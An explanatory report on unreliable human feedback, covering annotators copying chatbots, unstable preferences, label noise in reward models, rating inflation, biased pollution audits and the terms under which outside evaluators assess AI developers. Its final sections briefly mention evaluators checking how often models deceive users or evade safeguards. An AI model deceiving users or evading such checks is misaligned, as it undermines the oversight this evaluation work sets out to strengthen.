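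The method works best if the company's chatbot resembles the one the annotators are using. Otherwise, two people who copy the same unknown chatbot will agree in ways that the answers from the company's chatbot don't account for. Zhang and colleagues tested their assumptions on two sets of subjective labels with five types of language model. When the company and the cheats used the same model, and after adjusting for that model's answer, people's own answers agreed with each other more strongly than copied answers did. That is enough to detect people who copy a chatbot or click at random on some of their tasks, but the method isn't guaranteed to catch someone who forms an opinion and then strategically mixes it with the chatbot's answer. The cheats in these tests were simulated, so the method's effect on real annotators is unknown.

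Peer prediction can also penalise sincere annotators. A careful annotator whose taste is unrelated to everyone else's would score about 0, the same as someone clicking at random. A company that wants to learn about minority preferences can't treat every low score as evidence of cheating.

### Honesty oaths

Golden questions and peer prediction penalize carelessness, while an oath is meant to make lying feel worse. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of such oaths, with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money in online tasks and could then evade tax on it. Some first took one of 21 oaths, which 44 researchers had helped to propose and select, and others took none.

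Ten of the 21 oaths clearly raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The best one nearly halved evasion, according to the Prague University of Economics and Business's summary of the study. The other 11 had no clear effect, so a company can't assume that just any oath will help.

Declaring income honestly takes little effort, however. Jacquemet and colleagues also tested an oath on a task where honesty did take effort. Before the coin tosses, they asked another 682 workers to swear on their honour to answer truthfully, and all but two agreed. The share who reported ten heads fell from 17.8% to 12.9%, but the share who answered too fast to have tossed the coin barely changed, from 42.6% to 40.0%. Workers who had sworn did spend about half a minute longer on the rest of the survey, so the oath may have made them more thoughtful about some questions.

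In the audit example, an oath that added $1 to everyone's lying cost would change the behaviour only of people whose lying cost was between $1 and $2. It would not affect someone who doesn't regard a quick click as a lie. A promise to read both answers in full might work better than a general promise to be truthful, because it mentions the effort, but neither experiment tested such wording.

Asking for an oath afterwards can help identify cheats. Jacquemet and colleagues asked the workers in the other group to swear that the number they had just reported was true, and told them that refusing would not affect their pay. About 10% refused. Of these, 62% had claimed ten heads, compared with 13% of those who swore. Workers who had skipped the tosses were also more likely to refuse. The oath would probably stop working if a company withheld pay from those who refused, because liars would then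 have a reason to swear.

### Low pay, insecurity and unclear instructions

A critic of this view could reply that poor working conditions cause more bad ratings than dishonesty does. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States in 2025. The workers reported a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. A quarter spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents said they were paid for waiting time. At the median wage, someone who waits eight unpaid hours on top of 29 paid ones earns $11.76 an hour overall.

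Almost a third of the workers had been suspended, usually without pay, and 86% said the standards they had to meet to keep their jobs were somewhat or very unclear. Many had a time allowance for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker described being paid for five minutes to check a video that could last three hours. The union and TechEquity recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, so these percentages may not hold for annotators in general.

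Some bad ratings involve no false claim. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that Google's raters used to skip specialised answers they weren't qualified to judge. In late 2024, Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who follows that guidance can give a mistaken rating in good faith. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 papers, interviewed ten researchers and identified five sources of faulty annotations: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. Carelessness can cause errors, but the other four sources can make an honest, careful person look unreliable.

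Confusion can also lead people to use chatbots. In Zulkey (2024), *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, Janet Xu, one of the researchers behind the survey of 800 Prolific users, says that many who used AI did so when they found the instructions unclear. The most common reason was wanting help to express their thoughts, which is different from wanting to avoid thinking. Many who never used AI said that doing so would be cheating or would harm the research.

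Poor conditions affect the annotator's calculation about saving effort, so the two explanations don't really compete. If a company pays for 20 minutes of a task that takes 40, an annotator on $15 an hour can take a shortcut to avoid the 20 unpaid minutes, which saves the $5 in the audit example. Insecure work also means an annotator has less to lose by getting caught. Someone who expects the project to end soon might value the lost work at $30 instead of $60. The expected penalty then falls to $1.50, and only people with a lying cost above $3.50 will be careful.

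The evidence that low pay causes shortcuts is weaker than this reasoning suggests. Xu and Malkin paid $15 an hour for the same survey on both platforms, and estimated chatbot use was 8% on one and 84% on the other. On Prolific, doubling the survey's length at the same hourly rate did not increase chatbot use. In the coin-toss experiment, 36% of low-income workers skipped the tosses, compared with 49% of middle-income workers. Pay may still matter over months of work, since one well-paid survey can't relieve all the pressure on someone who depends on these platforms for a living.

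Unclear instructions and low pay also do not easily explain the coin-toss results. The instruction to toss a coin ten times was only a few words long. The survey took around five minutes and paid $1, about what a typical Mechanical Turk worker earned in half an hour. Jacquemet and colleagues tentatively suggest that workers saw the tosses as a slow way to produce a random number but thought their survey answers might matter to the research. An annotator who believes that nobody will use a rating has a similar reason to make one up.

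## The view that annotators often have no settled preference to report

If annotators often make up a choice on the spot because the form requires one, dishonesty is not the main problem. An honesty oath or a payment scheme that rewards sincerity cannot help someone who compares two polite greetings and has no preference between them.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no opinion on the question. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several issues, people's answers to a survey question were only weakly related to the answers they gave to the same question later. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this research to AI training, explain that people give non-attitudes to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

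A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind. The answer is sincere, but different wording might have produced a different one. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues place annotators' responses on a spectrum. Non-attitudes carry no information about a person's values, constructed preferences carry some, and genuine preferences, which stay the same over time and across wordings, carry the most. A separate category, measurement artifacts, covers responses caused by a problem with the task, such as confusion about what to rate. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have genuine preferences when one answer is clearly better, but are more worried about judgements of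 harm, political neutrality and other matters of value.

### Rating the same reply twice

Their first dataset, PRISM, contains ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries, who scored chatbot replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which someone had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, the reply and the model were exactly the same, and the researchers sorted these by hand:

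| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A routine reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but not fully formed | 1 | A reply agreeing that no insurrection leader can be a good person | 63, 85 |

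These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show that most PRISM ratings are non-attitudes. The sorting also depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the exchange. Participants couldn't see the slider's numbers, which may explain some of the smaller gaps.

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests they considered equivalent. In 17% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a very similar request worded differently.

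### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also compared how much each person's harm ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across a random selection of that person's ratings. They report that removing highly inconsistent annotators changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100.

Their detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13-point gap is between the more consistent half of annotators, who saw more harm, and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much. The majority labels come from simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of consistent annotators gave a different label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and panels of inconsistent annotators for 11 (7%). The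 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two.

The measure may also count careful judgement as inconsistency. Li and colleagues deliberately included requests ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so someone who distinguishes mild from severe requests about self-harm will rate them very differently. They also took 64% of the requests from the middle of the range, where a small change in the panel can easily flip a label. The percentages would probably be lower for ordinary training data.

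### Defending a choice they never made

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators notice when someone reverses their choice. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI replies. After some of the choices, Wu showed them the reply they had supposedly selected on a new page and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, this was actually the reply they had rejected.

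Participants failed to point out 91% of the 200 swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and an earlier experiment with photographs of faces found a rate of 87%. One of Wu's participants had chosen a reply that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

| What the justification showed | Share of swaps |
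|---|---|
| The participant said this was not their choice | 9% |
| The reasons fitted the reply they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The reasons fitted the reply they had rejected | 21% |
| The reasons were too vague to fit either | 35.5% |

The 21% who gave reasons for the rejected reply are the clearest evidence of unsettled preferences. Those whose reasons fitted their real choice may have had a preference and missed the swap. Others may have noticed but not wanted to object. Nine participants objected to none of their four swaps but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. If they noticed at the time, they knowingly justified a choice they hadn't made.

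The experiment shows that a fluent written justification is poor evidence of a settled preference. The original choices may still have been right, because Wu swapped the replies only after people had chosen.

### Moral judgements that change within days

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in features such as number of dependent children and expected years of life after a transplant. The 404 people in the main analysis had passed every attention check and completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, in varying order.

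On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed their minds more when the features favored different options. Those who took longer to decide gave slightly less stable answers, which is hard to explain by haste alone.

Some of these changes may be improvements. Many participants came to rely on fewer features, either because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Neither kind of change involves a lie, but Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer should ignore a change due to tiredness, might want to follow one due to reflection, and can't tell which it was from the choices alone.

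Choices between chatbot replies seem even less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. They were more consistent when they had first called one reply "much better" (74%) than when they had called it "slightly better" (59%).

The 68% could arise in two different ways. People would agree with themselves 68% of the time if they had a firm preference in 36% of comparisons and chose at random in the other 64%, or if they leaned towards one reply in every comparison and chose it 80% of the time. The first group would have many non-attitudes and the second would have none, so researchers can't distinguish the two groups by asking a question twice.

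### Stated priorities and rewarded answers

If people have settled preferences, what they say they want should match what they reward. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared the two for 1,396 PRISM participants, who had said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factual accuracy and creativity, before rating replies.

Length, which was not in the survey, had the strongest link with ratings. A reply that was one standard deviation longer than others to the same prompt scored about 5.6 points higher. Chen and colleagues measured the seven qualities from the text, for example by counting numbers and names as a sign of factual content. With these measures, people's stated priorities did not, on average, predict their ratings.

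These rough measures may explain the mismatch. People who said they valued a quality did give higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong in it. And people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight, which is consistent with a lasting preference about length.

Chen and colleagues also show that a researcher could easily miss such a preference. They split each person's conversations randomly in half and used each half to estimate how much weight that person gave to length, formatting and other features. The two estimates were almost unrelated. But their simulations produced the same result for people with stable differences in taste, because a typical participant had only six conversations.

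### How many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate

Wu tested how unreliable choices affect training by reversing some of the labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons and training reward models on the result. Wu had to reverse 16% of the labels to halve the average gap between a small model's rewards for preferred and rejected answers, and 33% to halve it for a larger model.

Ordinary accuracy barely changed, because it measures only how often the better answer gets the higher reward, however small the gap. The middle columns below show the results of applying the Bradley-Terry formula to an answer, A, that 90% of annotators prefer. The last column gives Wu's results for the small model.

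| Labels reversed | Share choosing A | A's reward lead | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.2 | – |
| 10% | 82% | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 |

A still wins with 30% of labels reversed, but by a much smaller margin. To see whether this matters in use, Wu had each small reward model pick the best of up to 64 replies to a prompt. When scored by a model trained on the original labels, the picks got worse as more labels were reversed, and at 50% they were no better than random. Yet each damaged model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more replies to choose from, so a developer who relied on those scores would see nothing wrong.

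An annotator with no preference does less damage than these figures suggest, because a random choice matches the better answer half the time. Making about a third of the labels random does as much harm as reversing a sixth of them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested random labels directly. On a benchmark where guessing scores about 0.5, a reward model scored 0.84 with no added noise, 0.80 when a quarter of the labels were random and 0.76 when half were.

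The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the two answers were closest in quality, the reward model learned almost nothing useful. Reversing the 30% where the difference was clearest did much less harm. This result is worrying because annotators are most likely to lack a preference in close cases. However, Wu reversed every label in the group, while undecided annotators would get about half of them right.

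The effect of reversed labels also depends on the training method. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on comparisons. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that two common methods of this kind got worse quickly as the share of reversed labels rose, while versions designed to tolerate errors declined less.

These results apply to false labels from any source, whether lies, careless clicks or non-attitudes. Errors are also harder to detect when they favour the same kind of answer, as choices copied from a chatbot can. Wu checked accuracy against labels that had not been tampered with, but a company's test labels usually come from the same sort of people as its training labels. If those people all favour long answers, a reward model that does the same will look accurate.

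### Why unstable answers can still be useful

Pooling many people's answers can recover a preference too weak to see in one person's. Suppose half of a group choose at random between two answers and the other half pick the better one 70% of the time, so that 60% of all choices are right. A majority of five people will be right 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) supports this reasoning, because reward learning still improved in the expected way when noise had flipped a third of the labels, though it probably needed more comparisons.

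The best evidence for pooling comes from PRISM itself, the source of the inconsistent greetings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the pooled PRISM ratings and invited 530 of the original participants back two years later. In blind comparisons, participants preferred it to a generic model. A version that also used each person's own past ratings did only slightly better. The ratings therefore contained lasting information about what people like, despite the noise.

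But the tuned models were also wordier and more flattering, which people rewarded in short conversations and might regret later. Pooling people's judgments removes random errors but keeps any taste or bias they share. The same caution applies to *LLMAdBench* (2026), which asked people to compare ways of placing adverts in chatbot replies. Preferences from random halves of the data matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97, but a shared bias would also produce such a match.

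Training annotators and asking clearer questions can also help. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people how a simple driving game was scored. They then taught some to judge a route by the points it had earned so far, and others by how good the decisions along it were. When people in both groups compared two routes, their choices matched the standard they had learned much more closely than untrained people's choices did.

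Changing only the question, by asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" instead of which one people preferred, had a smaller effect. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no clear effect. These groups had only nine or ten people each. When participants moved to a new game, training in judging decisions no longer clearly affected their choices. Training also only partly answers Ghafouri and colleagues, because it can make people apply a standard consistently, but if they had no preference before, that standard comes from the developer.

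People can also give steady answers while disagreeing with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two replies were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, their second rating was always within one point of their first, which would happen only about half the time with random ratings. But different annotators often disagreed about the same pair. A company that discarded every contested label would lose these stable differences of opinion along with the random error.

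### Telling a non-attitude from a lie

A liar has a private view that the report contradicts. To look for one, a company could ask the same question several times in a setting where the answer affects nobody, and then again where the answer has consequences, such as a client seeing it or a model learning from it. The likely patterns are:

| Annotator | Answers without consequences | Answers with consequences |
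|---|---|---|
| Honest, with a settled preference | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| Lying, with a settled preference | Stay the same | Shift towards whatever benefits the annotator |
| Constructing a preference | Change with the wording | Change with the wording, and with any new consideration |
| No preference | Vary at random | Vary at random, or follow any small incentive |

The first column matters most because a shift in someone's answers when consequences appear suggests a lie only if their earlier answers were stable. A person with no preference loses nothing by choosing the answer that benefits them.

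The company would also need golden questions to identify annotators whose answers vary because they aren't reading. A "no preference" button would let honest annotators say they have no view, though others would use it to save effort.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. That would identify annotators who answer at random, but it would miss a liar who gives the same false answer every time. To catch that person, the company would have to ask for answers that carried no consequences, and the annotator would have to believe this.

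## The view that evaluators soften reports about those they know or depend on

An evaluator can have a firm opinion and still report a kinder one. They may feel sorry for the people they are judging, fear a bad reaction, or need those people's money or cooperation later. On this view, most false reports are too favorable, so a company can't cancel out the errors by collecting more reports.

To show that someone softened a report, researchers need a second source for what that person thought or saw. A study of a freelancing website compared employers' public ratings with their private ones for the same jobs, and in a study in India, a separate team repeated auditors' measurements.

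### Public stars and private opinions

In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) studied a large website where employers hire people for remote work such as programming, design and data entry. At the end of a job, the employer rates the worker from one to five stars on each of six qualities, including skill and communication, and the site combines these ratings into a public score. The share of workers who received a perfect score rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Scores also rose in the four other online marketplaces for which the researchers could get data.

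To check whether workers had simply improved, Filippas and colleagues used a private rating that the site tried out for ten months, which neither workers nor other employers could see. During that time the average private rating fell, while the average public rating for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who privately said they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. Almost no employers gave a low public rating to a worker they had rated well in private. Andrey Fradkin and colleagues similarly found that some Airbnb guests who privately would not recommend a host still gave the host a high public rating.

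A gap between the two ratings doesn't always mean the employer lied. An employer might think that someone did decent work but was unpleasant, and so give four stars and never hire them again. But that would not explain why the public and private averages moved in opposite directions.

The private ratings covered only ten months, so the researchers used employers' written comments to study the full six years. They trained a program on early comments to predict star ratings from the text, then applied it to later comments. The comments became more positive over time, but the star ratings rose much faster. By this measure, more than half of the rise in scores came from lower standards. The true share could be higher, because employers may have started writing kinder comments too. Even identical sentences came with more stars in the later period.

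In the site's own surveys, some employers said they feared retaliation and others said they didn't want to harm the worker. The site reveals both sides' ratings at the same time, so a worker can't retaliate with a bad rating. But the worker can still complain, criticise the employer elsewhere or refuse to help with a later problem.

### Why standards keep falling

Kindness and fear can explain why scores are high, but not why they keep rising. Filippas and colleagues argue that scores keep rising because a given score does more harm as other people's scores go up. For example, three stars looks ordinary when the average is 3.5 but terrible when it is 4.8.

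Suppose an employer thinks a job deserves three stars. Each star of exaggeration causes the employer $2 worth of discomfort, which is a lying cost. Each star below the site's average causes $3 worth, through sympathy for the worker or the trouble of dealing with complaints. The employer picks the rating with the lowest total:

| Average score on the site | 3 stars (honest) | 4 stars | 5 stars | Employer gives |
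|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | $1.50 | $2.00 | $4.00 | 3 stars |
| 4.0 | $3.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 | 4 stars |
| 4.5 | $4.50 | $3.50 | $4.00 | 4 stars |
| 4.8 | $5.40 | $4.40 | $4.00 | 5 stars |

The employer's opinion of the work and dislike of lying are the same in every row. If a few generous people raise the average from 3.5 to 4, this employer starts exaggerating too, which raises the average further and puts pressure on the next employer to do the same.

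The researchers' own model is simpler, with only good and bad ratings. Its only stable outcome is that everybody receives a good rating regardless of how well they worked, even though raters get some benefit from telling the truth. The working paper concluded that rating systems eventually make themselves irrelevant. The journal version, *Reputation inflation* (2022), claims only that such systems become less informative in the long run.

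When rating standards have fallen far enough, it is unclear whether a generous rating is still a lie. If everyone knows that five stars means "no serious complaints", an employer who gives five stars to an adequate worker misleads only newcomers. But readers can no longer tell adequate workers from excellent ones from their ratings.

### When the private ratings became public

After ten months, the site began showing employers each worker's average private rating. It released the ratings in batches, so a worker couldn't tell which employer had given which rating unless everyone in the batch had given the lowest or everyone had given the highest.

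The private ratings started to rise immediately. The tone of the written comments barely changed, so a sudden improvement in the work is unlikely to explain the rise. Filippas and colleagues calculate that the average would have reached the maximum in about seven years if the rise had continued at the same pace.

Near-anonymity gave employers some protection from retaliation, but it did not keep their ratings candid. This suggests that many of them also disliked harming the worker, whether from sympathy or from guilt aversion. Fear may also have played a part, because some employers may have expected a bad rating to be traced to them, and workers now had a reason to ask for good ones. In either case, employers were franker when their answers had no consequences for the worker, which is a problem for anyone who wants a rating to be both honest and useful.

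### Auditors who depended on polluters

The employers on the website paid the people they rated, but evaluators can also be paid by those they evaluate. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement.

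Under the usual system, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Most were textile plants, where a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees. With fees this low, some auditors were probably making up readings instead of taking them, which saved effort as well as pleasing the client.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the rules:

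- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others earned 40,000 or 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the usual system, without having warned the auditors that they might. These auditors had reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% were.

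Most of the auditors' readings for particles (73%) fell just inside the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a narrow pass attracts less attention from the regulator than a very clean result would. If so, the auditors were doing what some of the Zurich students did when they reported a 4 instead of a 5. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, which suggests that a narrow pass may also have been the easiest number to invent.

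Across all the pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some misreporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' readings for particles still fell just inside the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, presumably because they faced the harshest penalties once the regulator received accurate reports.

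### Which part of the reform worked

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules than under the old ones. The result therefore isn't explained by more honest auditors choosing to work under the new rules. As in the experiments on bribery and on reporting to a person, conditions changed behaviour without any change in who was reporting.

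The experiment can't show which condition mattered, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that each would have been weak alone. An auditor who was paid a higher fee but never checked could keep the extra money and still accept a side payment from the plant. If auditors were checked but not randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still help them get hired again. If they were randomly assigned but had no fixed fee, the price might not cover the cost of taking the readings.

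The researchers have some evidence that the accuracy bonus improved reporting further in the second year, but they did not assign it at random. The higher fee alone probably did little, because it raised an auditor's income by about 21,000 rupees per plant, while taking the readings properly cost about 26,000 more than making them up.

This study shows that evaluators became much more honest when clients could neither choose nor pay them and somebody else repeated part of their work. It therefore doesn't prove that ending payment by clients is enough to make evaluators honest.

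### The terms for evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers choose the outside organisations that assess them, as plants in Gujarat do. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and uses Anthropic's offices and equipment. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR will publish its own results and that Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions.

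METR relies mainly on donations. It does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones, but it makes significant use of free access to the companies' models.

Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it would prefer a pooled fund or government funding, neither of which exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so the two companies are each other's customers. By Anthropic's own criteria, an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company it assesses and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

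In November, OpenAI announced pilot agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab will spend six weeks reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

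These terms can be compared with the two systems in Gujarat:

| | Gujarat, usual system | Gujarat, new rules | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | The plant | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | OpenAI, which must also approve individual staff |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | METR's donors | Not OpenAI, though it covers computing and workspace |
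| What control does the assessed party have over the report? | It could make payment depend on the result | It could no longer do so | It can redact non-public information | It can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months, negotiated a limit on redactions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not to request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

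Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce does not consider its access comparable to an employee's.

### Does dependence soften these reports?

None of these terms is evidence that an evaluator has misreported anything. The most direct information about the effect of dependence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this influenced the process. It let any company withdraw without public notice before approving the release of its information, and it set itself a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering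 claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful evaluator with no relationship to protect might also have left out a weak and marginal claim. METR disclosed an influence on what it emphasized and omitted, not a false statement. This is roughly the kind of effect we would expect from the experiments on rewards, since people seem to lie less when others can check the facts.

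Some critics think personal ties matter as much as access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that comparable ties would probably disqualify an accountant from an audit. The freelancing study gives this concern some support, because employers there softened their ratings even of people they never wanted to hire again. But the ties alone don't show that METR's findings are more lenient than a stranger's would be.

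AI evaluators may also be less lenient than the auditors in Gujarat. The regulator there thought the audits were unreliable and hardly used them, so a plant needed only a cheap document showing it had complied. An AI developer that wants to reassure governments and customers gains little from an evaluator nobody believes, so it may prefer a strict one, at least until it expects a damaging verdict. Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI for falling short of Altman's promise but still considers all four of its choices good.

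Redactions make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an evaluator was lenient. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers progress faster. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions affected important evidence, and did so, but readers still can't check its reasoning the way the engineering colleges checked the auditors' readings.

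Transluce will give a complete, unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but this may not make the report any franker. Private ratings on the freelancing site were candid while they had no consequences, but rose once they did. The report can also have consequences, because the committee can act on it.

A better test could work like the repeat visits in Gujarat. A second organisation, with no relationship to the developer, could rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests under the same confidentiality rules. It could check how often a model deceived its users or evaded a safeguard, but it would have more trouble checking a judgement that overall risk is low, because honest experts can disagree about that.

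Comparing an evaluator's existing reports is a weaker test. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 METR evaluation reports since 2023. METR produced 12 in partnership with developers and three with no company involvement. Those three all concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, so any difference in tone could reflect the models rather than METR's relationship with the developers.

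### Raters who judge a chatbot

Annotators usually compare two answers, which protects against general kindness because a rater who has to choose between A and B can't be generous to both. Giving everything five stars would hide the difference between a good reply and a poor one. Since a reward model depends only on differences between answers, it is unaffected if raters would have scored both answers a star too high. An evaluator may still favour answer A if they know that colleagues built the system behind it, or want to push that system up a public ranking. A company can reduce that risk by hiding which system wrote which answer.

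Users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are closer to the employers on the freelancing site, because they judge one reply at a time. But they have less reason to be lenient, since a chatbot doesn't lose work after a bad rating and can't complain about the user to other people. In Filippas and colleagues' model, rating inflation depends on how much the rated party can make the rater suffer for a bad score. The researchers suggest this is why ratings of Amazon products and Yelp restaurants are more spread out than ratings of individual people. If users see a chatbot as a product, their ratings should be fairly blunt.

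That is an inference from marketplaces, and it depends on what users believe. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may feel rude giving it a bad rating, even if they know it can't be hurt. A developer could test this by randomly assigning users to give a rating either within the conversation or on a separate page that the chatbot can't access. If users soften their ratings out of politeness, the ratings given within the conversation should be higher. Random assignment would make the test more reliable, because users who seek out a separate feedback page may be unusually annoyed.

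## The view that people use feedback to influence what the AI learns

Someone who knows that a system learns from their answers may use those answers to teach it something. For example, a rater who slightly prefers blunt replies may overstate that preference. This rater has read both replies and isn't afraid of anyone's reaction. They misreport because they care about what the system will do next.

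### Turning down money to teach an AI fairness

The best evidence that people use feedback to influence what an AI learns comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A purely selfish second player would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

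Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had people on Prolific respond to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 from a $10 pot. Participants understood that half of the offers came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI that they would face in a later session. In each round, a picture of a webcam and a line of text reminded them of this. Another 103 participants heard nothing about training.

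People who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers (defined as $1 to $3) than people who didn't, and about as many fair ones. Their motive could have been selfish, since a fairer AI would offer them more in the later session, where the bonus rate was three times as high. Treiman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 335 people and told one group that only other people would face the AI. That group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to face the AI themselves, and more often than people who weren't training one.

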